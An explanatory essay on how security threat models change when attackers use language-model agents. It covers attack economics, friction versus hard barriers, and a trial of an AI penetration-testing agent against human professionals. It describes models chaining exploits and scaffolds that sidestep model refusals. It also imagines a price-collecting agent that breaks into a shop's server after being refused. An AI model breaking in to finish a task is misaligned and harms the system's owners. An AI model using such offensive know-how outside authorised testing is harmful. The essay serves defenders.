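# How security threat models change when the attacker is a language model

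## What a threat model assumes about the attacker

A threat model is a statement of what a defender wants to protect, from whom, and what the defender assumes the attacker is able and willing to do. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because nobody can defend against everything. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, treats threat modelling as a kind of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, organises the work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. The finished document usually lists the assumptions, which people can check or challenge as the threats change.

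Many of those assumptions are about how long a person will keep at a dull task, how many people have the skill, and how much one person can do at once. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now run commands on a computer as well as write text, and some have carried out large parts of real intrusions. A language model does not tire, and an attacker who has one copy running can start fifty more. Some defences may therefore rely on human limits that these models don't have.

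### One company's threat model

OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a guide for code reviewers, starts with assets (what an attacker would want), entry points (where an outsider can interact with the system) and trust levels (what the system lets each kind of user do). For a company of forty people that sells bicycle parts online, the main asset is the customer database. The company's other assets are its public web server, which the shop needs to operate, and its staff accounts, which matter mostly because they give access to everything else. The entry points are the website, the staff login page and the staff's email. A visitor may browse, a customer may see their own orders, an employee may see everyone's orders, and an administrator may change anything.

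The company then asks who might attack, and writes down something like this:

| Likely attacker | What the company assumes they can do | What it assumes they will not do |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunist with downloaded tools | Try leaked passwords and published flaws on thousands of sites | Write new attack code, or stay long at a site that resists |
| Ransomware crew | Buy or steal a login, spread through the network, encrypt files and demand payment | Spend weeks on a firm that can pay little |
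| Espionage group | Find flaws that nobody else knows of and stay hidden for months | Take an interest in bicycle parts |
| Resentful employee | Misuse the access they already have | Break into systems they do not understand |

Incident records suggest that the company should worry about its login page before its web server. The security firm Sophos (2026) reviewed 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 and traced 67% of them to identity-related weaknesses, such as stolen or guessed passwords. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 16% of cases.

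The right-hand column of the table does a lot of the protecting, and most of it comes down to four assumptions about people:

1. Attackers sleep.
2. Skilled attackers are few.
3. An attacker follows one or two leads at a time.
4. Attackers skip targets of little value.

### How well the four assumptions describe people

There is good but limited evidence that attackers sleep. Microsoft charted the activity of Storm-0558, an espionage group that it places in China, from April to July 2023 and found that its core hours were 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. China time, Monday to Friday. Group-IB's *Inflexible schedule* describes a similar day for another group, APT41, which started at nine and stopped around seven. But ransomware crews seem to prefer the hours when their victims are asleep. In Sophos's cases, attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. The company therefore can't assume that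 nights are safe, but it can expect pauses when a particular crew stops work and Tuesday evening's alert is still worth reading on Wednesday morning.

Skill is scarce because the work is slow even for skilled people. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding a previously unknown flaw can take months of expert research. Some defenders already take advantage of the attacker's limits. IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* describes a US intelligence research programme whose defences exploit human decision biases and try to waste the attacker's time and effort.

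The assumption that an attacker pursues only one or two leads has the least direct support. *Lessons Learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot* (2007) describes intruders in a honeypot, a decoy computer that records what visitors do. When a download failed, the intruders left, then came back hours or days later and tried the same command again. A person with limited attention would do this, but so would someone who hoped the connection had recovered.

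Most small companies depend heavily on the fourth assumption, and it has the best-developed theory behind it. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the textbook threat model, in which one attacker keeps trying against one defender until something works. Against such an attacker the defender must block every possible attack. But the model cannot apply to everyone. With two billion people online and even two million attackers, users would outnumber attackers a thousand to one. An attacker who wants money has to choose, and stays in business only if

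E{G} − C > 0,

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack, counting the failures, and C is the cost, including the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. Herley calls this cost "the principal brake on attacker effort".

Choosing targets is hard because profitable victims are rare and look much like everyone else. If d is the share of targets that would be profitable and T is the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even, the attacker needs a visible sign that is at least T/d times as common among profitable targets as among the others. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, so the sign has to be 500 times as common. Few signs are that good, so most profitable targets escape. If the cost of an attack falls a hundredfold and the gain stays the same, one success in 2,000 attacks is enough, the ratio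 drops to 5, and quite crude signs will do. If the cost fell to zero, the constraint would vanish and the attacker could keep attacking everyone, as the textbook model assumes.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models push costs in this direction. They write the value of an attack as

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

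Writing an exploit, a working method for abusing a flaw, takes less work for a program with 10,000 users than for one with ten million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals have therefore mostly left small programs alone. They have also had to choose between tailoring an attack to one rich victim and using the same crude attack on millions, because tailoring took human labour. A model can do that work. If 10% of its attempts fail because it reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

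Making one step of an attack easier leads to more attacks only if that step was what held attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, which means sending deceptive messages. ChatGPT made fluent emails easy to produce in late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. One industry group recorded a sharp drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Writing the email was probably never what limited phishing. Herley makes a similar point about stolen bank passwords, which earn little without people willing to move the money. The bicycle company may therefore keep some of its protection even when breaking in takes almost no effort.

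### Stages, techniques and unknown flaws

An attacker who wants the customer database has to get through several stages. The first is reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns what software the shop runs and who works there. Then the attacker needs first access, perhaps through a password that an employee also used elsewhere. Next, the attacker gains privileges by turning an ordinary account into one with an administrator's powers. The attacker then moves from the first computer to the one that holds the database, which is called lateral movement. The last stage is taking the data. Other schemes divide the sequence differently, and the Cyberattack Chain that Rodriguez and colleagues use has seven stages, but in all of them the defender has several chances to notice the attack.

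For finer detail, defenders use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) describes it as a common language for defenders, grounded in real-world observations. Its tactics are the attacker's immediate goals, such as first access, and its techniques are the methods used to reach them, such as a phishing email written for one recipient. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers business networks, and adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to the recorded campaigns. Older studies count 14 tactics because they predate MITRE's April *Updates*, which split defence evasion in two. A known technique is any attack step already documented in public, whether or not it is in ATT&CK.

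Flaws in software can be known or unknown too. A known flaw is public and usually has a fix, but it stays dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. The patch window is the time between a flaw becoming known and a given system being repaired. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about when an attacker uses it, so there is no fix to install. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Chinese Hackers Are Exploiting Zero-Days In Under 24 Hours* (2026) describes a ransomware group, Storm-1175, that has used both kinds of flaw. It usually struck within days of a flaw's publication and sometimes within 24 hours. If the bicycle company installs fixes once a month, its threat model contains a guess about how fast attackers are, even if nobody wrote it down.

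### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, read the result and act again. Rodriguez and colleagues tested a very simple agent. A controlling program gave the model a challenge, the model answered with a command, and the program ran the command and returned the output. This repeated until the model found the hidden answer or used up 30 turns. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) contrasts agents, which revise their actions as results come in, with older attack tools, which follow fixed scripts.

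The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies tools, memory, instructions and sometimes sub-agents, which are further copies of the model that take on parts of the job. A scaffold can hold a model back or bring out more of its ability, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda caution that a test covers only one of the many set-ups an attacker could build.

A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write on a task, which in practice limits how long it may keep trying. Tokens are pieces of text about the length of a short word. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) gives its software attacker a budget that limits tokens, clock time and the risk of detection. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), which is about ordinary business agents, lists the controls that developers use to make agents stop, such as retry caps and time limits, and warns that these may be missing or ineffective. An agent often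 stops because it reaches a limit set in a configuration file, whereas a human intruder gives up out of boredom or because the pay is not worth it.

A threat model for such an attacker differs somewhat from the bicycle company's. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of honeypots, the attacker is an autonomous agent with a written brief and the address of a web application. The brief lists eight kinds of damage, any of which counts as success. The agent does not know what the application is, which flaw it has or whether a honeypot is present, and its brief includes an instruction to distrust convenient shortcuts. It can send any web traffic to the application but cannot reach the wider internet. The agent is limited by network rules, missing information and the end of the run. The threat model does not include a need for sleep or doubts about whether the target is worth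 the effort.

### Who decides to attack

A model attacker is a language model agent that carries out steps of an attack, whether or not a person ordered it. People also use models to help with attacks while carrying out the steps themselves. How well the company's four assumptions hold depends on who carries out which steps.

A person may use the model as a tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe attackers who ask a chatbot technical questions or get help with broken code, then do the rest themselves. This weakens the assumption that skill is scarce. The other three assumptions mostly hold, because a person still has to be awake, read the answers and decide what to try next.

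A person may instead direct a model that carries out most of the attack. The person picks the target and builds the scaffold, and the model runs the commands and decides on the next step. Sleep and divided attention then no longer matter much, but the value of the target still does, because somebody is paying for the tokens. There is no sharp boundary between this arrangement and one in which the model only assists, and an investigator cannot tell them apart just from the product used. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code, a tool built for agents. Yet 69% of the accounts used the model to help prepare attacks by developing malware and other tools, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside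 a network. TechInformed reports that the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also distinguished models that assist from models that execute, and judged that the systems of the time could not reliably execute a long attack without people.

In the remaining arrangement, a model attacks although nobody told it to. Suppose a supplier has an agent collect prices from the bicycle shop, and the web server refuses to serve it a page. The agent could treat the refusal as an obstacle to its task, look for a flaw and break in. No criminal is involved, and Herley's profit condition does not apply, because the agent would be breaking in to finish its task rather than to exploit a valuable target.

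### Four traits to compare

Comparing models with people as attackers is easier using traits that someone can observe in a log or a laboratory, because "better" is too vague to test.

Persistence means continuing to try after failure. The obvious measure is the number of further attempts, but repeats should be counted separately from real changes of approach. The human intruders of 2007 came back and typed the same failed command, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the early-2025 Google model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, sometimes got stuck in loops of minor variations. A single count would rate both as persistent even though neither was making progress. For a model, the count also means little without the token budget, because a run that ends after 30 commands doesn't show what the model would have done with 3,000.

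Creativity means finding new flaws or new combinations of known steps. An investigator can fairly easily verify that a flaw was new by checking whether it was public on the day of the attack. New combinations are harder to verify, and technique counts do not capture them. Guru and colleagues gave their highest risk score to a group that had a model run much of an espionage campaign. That group used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out for the way its agent chained the steps together, which ATT&CK had no entry for at the time of the study.

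Reliance on known techniques is the share of an attacker's steps that the public record already describes. An attack can consist entirely of known techniques and still be creative if it uses them in an order that nobody has tried. This reliance is not unique to models, as Sophos found that intruders often get in through valid accounts without needing any new tool or technique. Measurements of it can also make a catalogue of techniques look more complete than it is. All 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded fitted the ATT&CK catalogue, but they had selected reports with enough detail to map onto it, so their method was unlikely to find a technique that ATT&CK lacked.

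An attacker's speed depends on the time each step takes and the number of lines of work that run in parallel. Incident records give a baseline for the time per step. In Sophos's cases, attackers took about 3.4 hours from entry to reach the Active Directory server, which manages an organisation's accounts and permissions. Parallel work is much harder for a victim to see. An agent that takes a minute per step looks the same in the bicycle company's logs whether it is working on one target or five hundred. The model supplier's records show the difference, but if the attacker runs the model on their own machines, defenders may have no way to see it.

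## Which defences depend on the attacker's limits

The bicycle company could move its staff login page to an unusual address, or it could give every employee a hardware key, a small device that the login page checks for. Anyone who searches for long enough will find the page, but searching won't get them a hardware key. Both measures are worth having against people, who often go elsewhere when they face hours of dull work for an uncertain reward. The hidden login page may be worth very little against a language model.

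Friction is protection that works by making an attack slow, tedious or expensive. A hard barrier is protection that effort alone can't overcome, such as sound encryption or the lack of a network path. A measure that adds forty hours of dull work takes up a human attacker's working week. A model attacker uses tokens instead, and can split the work among forty copies if the task can be divided that way. Friction should therefore lose much of its value against a model attacker, while hard barriers should keep most of theirs.

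In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (7 April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described tests of a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its skill at attacks. At the end of a passage on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), they wrote that defences which rely mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries", because models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expected hard barriers to remain important. This is the judgement of people who had watched the model work, but they did not measure how much each defence slowed it.

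Three days later, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) gave advice based on the argument. Its examples of friction are extra machines that an intruder must pass through, rate limits, non-standard ports and login codes sent by text message. It recommends using hardware-bound credentials and expiring tokens, and leaving intruders no network path to follow. The table below applies the same test to the bicycle company. It sorts rate limits, expiring tokens and random memory addresses differently from Anthropic, because they seem to belong between friction and the defences Anthropic recommends.

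| Defence | What an attacker needs to get past it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Login page on a non-standard port | Time to look | Friction |
| Extra machines between web server and database | Patience to break into each one | Friction |
| Old code that nobody has reviewed lately | Willingness to read it | Friction |
| Login codes sent by text message | A way to intercept the code or trick someone into giving it | Friction |
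| Limit on login attempts | Time, or more accounts to try from | Mixed |
| Random memory addresses | A second flaw that reveals the addresses | Mixed |
| Tokens that expire | Speed | Mixed |
| Hardware login keys | The key itself | Hard barrier |
| Encrypted customer records | The decryption key | Hard barrier |
| Backup disk connected to nothing | Physical access | Hard barrier |

Guessing can also break encryption in principle, but a program that tried a trillion 128-bit keys a second for a billion years would have only about one chance in ten billion of finding the right one, so patience doesn't make the attack practical. Encryption can still fail if it is badly implemented. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report that the model found weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries, all of them mistakes in the code rather than in the underlying mathematics.

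### Defences that are partly both

Address randomisation is the hardest case to classify. The operating system puts the kernel's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who has found a way to overwrite memory does not know what they are overwriting. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues give this technique, KASLR, as an example of a hard barrier. But they also describe nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary Linux account full control, and in at least one of these it used a flaw to find the addresses. Randomisation therefore stops an attacker who has one flaw, but only adds work for an attacker who can find another, and how much work it adds depends on the model.

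Rate limits also may or may not depend on the attacker's patience. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If a lock allows one guess a minute, a patient attacker can try them all in a week. If the device erases itself after ten wrong guesses, the attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the PIN, however patient they are. Login pages usually work more like the slow lock, because if wrong guesses blocked an account permanently, any stranger could lock the staff out.

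Expiring tokens have the opposite weakness. A token is a digital pass that lets a person or program back in without another login. A stolen token stops working once it expires, so short-lived tokens do protect against what Anthropic calls "unlimited patience". But an attacker can use a stolen one-hour token for up to an hour, and one who takes a minute per step can do far more in that time than one who takes twenty.

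Obscurity can protect a system because the system is tedious to study or because it is unfamiliar. A company that keeps its source code secret relies mostly on the tedium of studying the finished program. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues had their model reconstruct plausible source code from finished programs and then search it for flaws, which suggests that this protection is already weak. Unfamiliarity may protect systems for longer. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that models do best on software resembling their training material, and that Mythos Preview is probably least able to break industrial controllers, medical devices and regional banking systems. They add that an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks. A later model might be able to break these systems without an expert's help.

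### What repeated attempts achieve

Suppose that each attempt on the company's web server succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of getting in after 10 attempts and a 95% chance after 300. A company that is fairly safe from an attacker who gives up after ten tries is therefore likely to be breached by an equally skilled one who keeps going. Such persistence has become cheap. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs looking for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. At that rate 300 runs would cost under $6,000, although reading source code offline is not the same as attacking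 a live server.

On a live server, the defender may notice. Let d be the chance that the defender catches and stops the attacker after a failed attempt. The attacker either succeeds now, with probability p, or fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and is back at the start. The chance S of ever succeeding therefore satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

S = p / (p + d(1 − p)).

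With p at 1% and d at 5%, S is about 17%, however long the attacker continues. This is much better for the company than the 95% above, and it requires only a 5% chance of noticing each failure.

The cap applies to one identity, meaning whatever the defender blocks, such as an account, an internet address, or a set of tools the defender has learned to recognise. An attacker who can return under another identity gets another 17% chance, and ten identities bring the total to about 84%.

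| Chance of catching each failed attempt (d) | Eventual success with one identity | With ten identities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 39% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 18% |

Detection therefore limits persistence only if starting again is expensive. At d = 5%, the attacker needs about six identities on average for each success. If each identity is a $5 throwaway account, six cost $30. If each new start needs a new zero-day worth $100,000, six cost $600,000, which no criminal will pay for a low-value customer list.

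Rate limits are useful because they give defenders time to notice an attack. The chance of catching an attacker often depends on how much time passes rather than how many attempts are made, because somebody has to read the alert. Without a limit, an attacker could make 100 attempts in the first hour and have a 63% chance of getting in before anyone looked. If the server allows one attempt an hour and the defender has a 5% chance each hour of noticing, the attacker's overall chance of getting in is again capped at 17%. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggests similar delays elsewhere, such as holding large file transfers until a person approves them. Delays that only waste the attacker's time are now much less useful than delays that give a defender time to act.

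### When trying again adds nothing

The formula for repeated attempts depends heavily on the attempts being independent, and a language model's attempts often are not. A model that misunderstands a system once may misunderstand it in the same way on its next 300 attempts.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary banking tasks, illustrates how much results can cluster by task. Each model attempted 25 tasks eight times. Anthropic's Opus passed six tasks every time, failed eight every time and had mixed results on eleven. Its chance of passing the same task twice in two tries, averaged over the tasks, was about 33%. At that rate, if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed about 1% of them all eight times, but it passed 24%. These tasks were not attacks, and the clustering could come entirely from differences between tasks, with independent attempts on each one.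 But an attacker would still find that retries help a great deal on some targets and hardly at all on others.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this does to averages. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts, and they confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems. Across many problems the average improves far more slowly, because a few problems with a tiny p stay unsolved for a very long time. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the average chance of at least one success in k attempts as

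1 − E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ],

where pᵢ is the success probability on problem i and E means the average over problems.

Suppose that half of a thousand shops have a p of 10% and the other half a p of 0.01%. With 100 attempts on each shop, the attacker gets into nearly all the weak shops and about 1% of the strong ones, or roughly half in total. If every shop had the average p of about 5%, the same number of attempts would break into 99% of them. An attacker who will take any shop still gets into many, but one who wants a particular shop may not get in, so the bicycle company needs to know which half it is in.

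In the Linux kernel tests, retries added little. Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans did not yield one working remote attack, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues credit to the kernel's layered defences. Attackers can vary their attempts, as these researchers did by telling each copy of the model to start from a different file, or they can wait for a better model. In one experiment, run without the Firefox browser's sandbox, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. On a rerun, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though Firefox had not been weakened in the meantime.

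An expired defence is one that held against earlier attackers but no longer does because attackers improved. The defence is unchanged, but the attacker's chance of eventual success has risen past what the defender can accept. This can happen because p rises, because attackers can afford a larger n, or because fresh identities get cheaper. Falling prices tend to raise the attacker's chance gradually, while a change in p can raise it suddenly. If a new model raises p from zero to 0.5%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts goes from no chance of success to a 78% chance.

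The change is also easy to miss. A defender who tried the new model ten times would see ten failures 95% of the time, as with the old one. Even 300 failures in a row don't quite rule out a p of 1%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) used 10,000 samples per problem to establish the true success rates it checked its predictions against, and few defenders will pay for that many.

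### Cheap attempts and expensive stages

Even where p is low, a cheap enough attempt can meet Herley's profit condition. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a simple economic model in which an attack that costs C and would yield V is worth making only if its chance of success is greater than C/V. If the customer database is worth $2,000 to a criminal, a serious attempt that takes $1,000 of human labour needs a more than 50% chance of success, while one that costs $20 needs more than 1%. Firms that were not worth attacking at the higher cost may have defences that no serious attacker has tested.

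In the same model, the defender should spend D on protection only if the attacker's chance of success stays below 1 − D/V. A company that spends $1,500 to protect $2,000 has to keep that chance below 25%. If attacks improve beyond that point, protection is no longer worth the cost. This assumes that the defender loses what the attacker gains. Usually the defender loses more, as the paper acknowledges, so real companies would have reason to keep defending at higher attack success rates.

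Lower costs matter most at the stages that were holding attackers back, as the phishing example suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues built their framework around these stages. They assembled a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks modelled on the basket of purchases that economists use to track inflation. They then identified the stages that cost attackers most, chose tests of AI ability to match them, and proposed tracking how far models reduce the cost of each.

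Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated the cost of each stage of thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. Each expert estimated the working days and expenses that a colleague of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. Labour was valued at $500,000 a year, and a stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious code, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and averaged 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%.

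With those shares, an attack would still cost 64% as much if models made only weaponisation free. If reconnaissance were free too, it would cost 45% as much. For the cost to fall a hundredfold, as in Herley's example, models would have to remove 99% of it, so almost every stage would have to get cheaper. Lohn makes the same point about time, because one slow part keeps the whole campaign slow.

The shares are probably quite different for a bicycle shop. The experts priced some of the most damaging attacks on record, whereas an intruder at a small firm can often use existing tools and may find it harder to turn the stolen data into money. In their 2025 paper on monetising exploits, Carlini and colleagues tested models on part of that last stage by searching half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for passwords. A conventional tool found just over 300 passwords, and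 just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The tool cost $1.50 and the cheapest suitable models $60 to $100, so the model is the better choice if a password is worth more than about 40 cents and sorting out the false hits costs nothing. Model prices have been falling, so this stage will not protect the shop for long if the thief wants passwords.

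### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others. The friction argument leaves out what defenders do with the same models.

Defenders can search their own code before an attacker does. Schneier points out in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security) that a defender only needs a model to find a flaw, while an attacker also needs it to build a working attack. He expects this advantage to shrink as stronger models reach the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers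 are now a standard defensive tool.

Using a model to find and fix flaws before an attacker can exploit them works best if both sides find the same flaws. Lohn imagines a defending model that finds and fixes a million weaknesses while a weaker attacking model finds a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker gets in. If the defender has fixed 99.9% of all weaknesses and the attacker's thousand are a random sample, the chance that at least one still works is 63%. At 99.99% fixed, it is still nearly 10%. But similar models tend to find the same weaknesses, so the attacker's thousand would not be a random sample. If the defender's model finds everything the attacker's would, the chance is close to zero. Models' tendency to fail in the same way each time, which makes retries less useful to an attacker, therefore also helps the defender here.

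The amount of effort also matters. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises an analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which extra investment on both sides tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low. The paper explains that a defender who has checked little of their own system has probably not found the flaw that the attacker finds, while one who invests enough can plausibly find every flaw. Large software companies may reach that point some years before the bicycle company.

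Defenders also have to patch the flaws they find. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published their results, developers had yet to patch more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found. Defenders have to test a fix before they install it, because a faulty one can do serious damage. In 2024, a faulty security update from the company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that attackers have stronger incentives to automate their work than defenders do, and face fewer barriers. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that defence will eventually win for phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to patch, though possibly after a few years of constant break-ins. Its outlook is worse for cars, electrical transformers and old banking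 systems. The forecast that defenders will benefit from the same tools is reasonable for software that updates itself, but for an organisation that installs fixes once a month, it is mostly a reason to install them more often.

Another reply is that an intruder has to avoid every alarm, while the defender needs only one to go off. The opposite saying, that an attacker needs to succeed only once, is just as common. Lohn lists both, and they are compatible. If an attack has five stages and each carries a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the intruder gets through unnoticed 33% of the time. With ten fresh starts, the chance that at least one gets through is 98%. More attempts also give defenders more to find, and Lohn notes that they can trace an attack to its source, disrupt the attacker's equipment and share what they have learned. An alarm at one shop makes a fresh start difficult if it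 lets a thousand others recognise the intruder's tools, but achieves very little if it only blocks one internet address.

The remaining reply is that ability on a benchmark is not the same as risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda divide risk into what could happen, how often it happens and how bad the consequences are, and they say that most tests of models measure only part of this. As a warning, they cite adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a program misread it. A 2013 paper on the subject had over 18,000 citations by early 2025, yet they knew of no documented case of a criminal using the mathematical version of the attack to cause harm. Mythos Preview itself did very well in security contests but could not reliably attack hardened networks alone in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, as Help Net Security's *Testing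 reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported.

That result describes one model in April 2026, so it is a poor basis for a threat model that has to last for years. The wider point is sound, because a benchmark score does not predict how many shops criminals will break into. But a company that keeps relying on friction until the incident statistics change risks being breached in the meantime.

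## Trials that set models beside human professionals

A model's test score is easier to interpret if people have done the same task. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the computer science networks of a large research university. The task was a penetration test, an attack that the owner authorizes and that produces a list of flaws to fix. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, also built one of the agents, a scaffold called ARTEMIS.

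### Ten hours on a university network

The networks contained about 8,000 machines, most running Unix-like systems. The university scanned for known flaws every month and had a strict patching policy, so its machines were probably better maintained than the bicycle company's. Everyone started with a student-level account and the same kind of virtual machine, with the standard attack tools installed. The professionals received $2,000 each for at least ten hours' work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

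ARTEMIS has a supervisor model that keeps a list of tasks and assigns them to sub-agents. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before the system submits it. At the end of a session, the software summarises its progress and starts a new session, so a run can last much longer than the model's working memory would otherwise allow. The researchers tested two versions. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other switched between five supervisor models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

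A participant's score was the sum, over all their valid flaws, of

severity + difficulty.

Each finding's score was the sum of its severity and difficulty points. Severity ran from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Difficulty depended on two ten-point ratings, D for detecting the flaw and E for exploiting it. Participants who exploited the flaw got D + E difficulty points, and those who only confirmed that it existed got D − 0.2E. A critical flaw rated 3 on both scales was therefore worth 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if only confirmed. This scoring rewards skill more than ordinary penetration testing does. It also rewards skill more than crime does, since criminals have no reason to prefer a harder flaw.

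The table shows some of the fifteen ranked participants. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a simpler agent from earlier research.

| Place | Participant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
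| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so the result doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the two. But the result comes from a single run, and an eleventh professional from the same pool would have finished first or second about 18% of the time by luck. The trial is decent evidence that the agent was in the same range as working professionals, and much weaker evidence that it was better than most of them.

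The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. But on Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A developer who tested GPT-5 only on the puzzles would have had no reason to think the scaffold mattered.

Three other scaffolds found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA, a penetration-testing scaffold, refused the task, and Incalmo, which follows a rigid plan, stalled during reconnaissance. ARTEMIS met no refusals, although it used the same underlying models as Claude Code and MAPTA. Whether a model refuses to attack can therefore depend on who builds the scaffold, and a threat model that assumes refusal depends on them too.

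### How the agent and the professionals worked

When a scan turned up something promising, ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate and carried on with the rest. It ran about three sub-agents at a time on average and eight at the peak. The professional who came third noticed a directory server that other participants reported as vulnerable, decided it was worth checking later, and never went back. This is only one case, but it is direct evidence for the assumption that a human attacker can follow only one or two leads at a time.

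After finding a flaw, the best professionals were more likely than ARTEMIS to use it to get further into the network. ARTEMIS tended to report the flaw and move on. This may be partly because the researchers had told it to find, exploit and log every vulnerability it could, whereas a criminal would give it a specific goal, such as getting the customer database.

ARTEMIS missed one of the most serious flaws on the network because it moved on too soon. Several machines were connected to TinyPilot, a device that lets someone operate a distant computer through a web page. Anyone who opened the page could control a Windows machine, and eight of the ten professionals discovered this. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. It searched the web for known flaws in TinyPilot, submitted some minor misconfigurations and left. Its trouble with graphical interfaces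 also led to false reports. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server had returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

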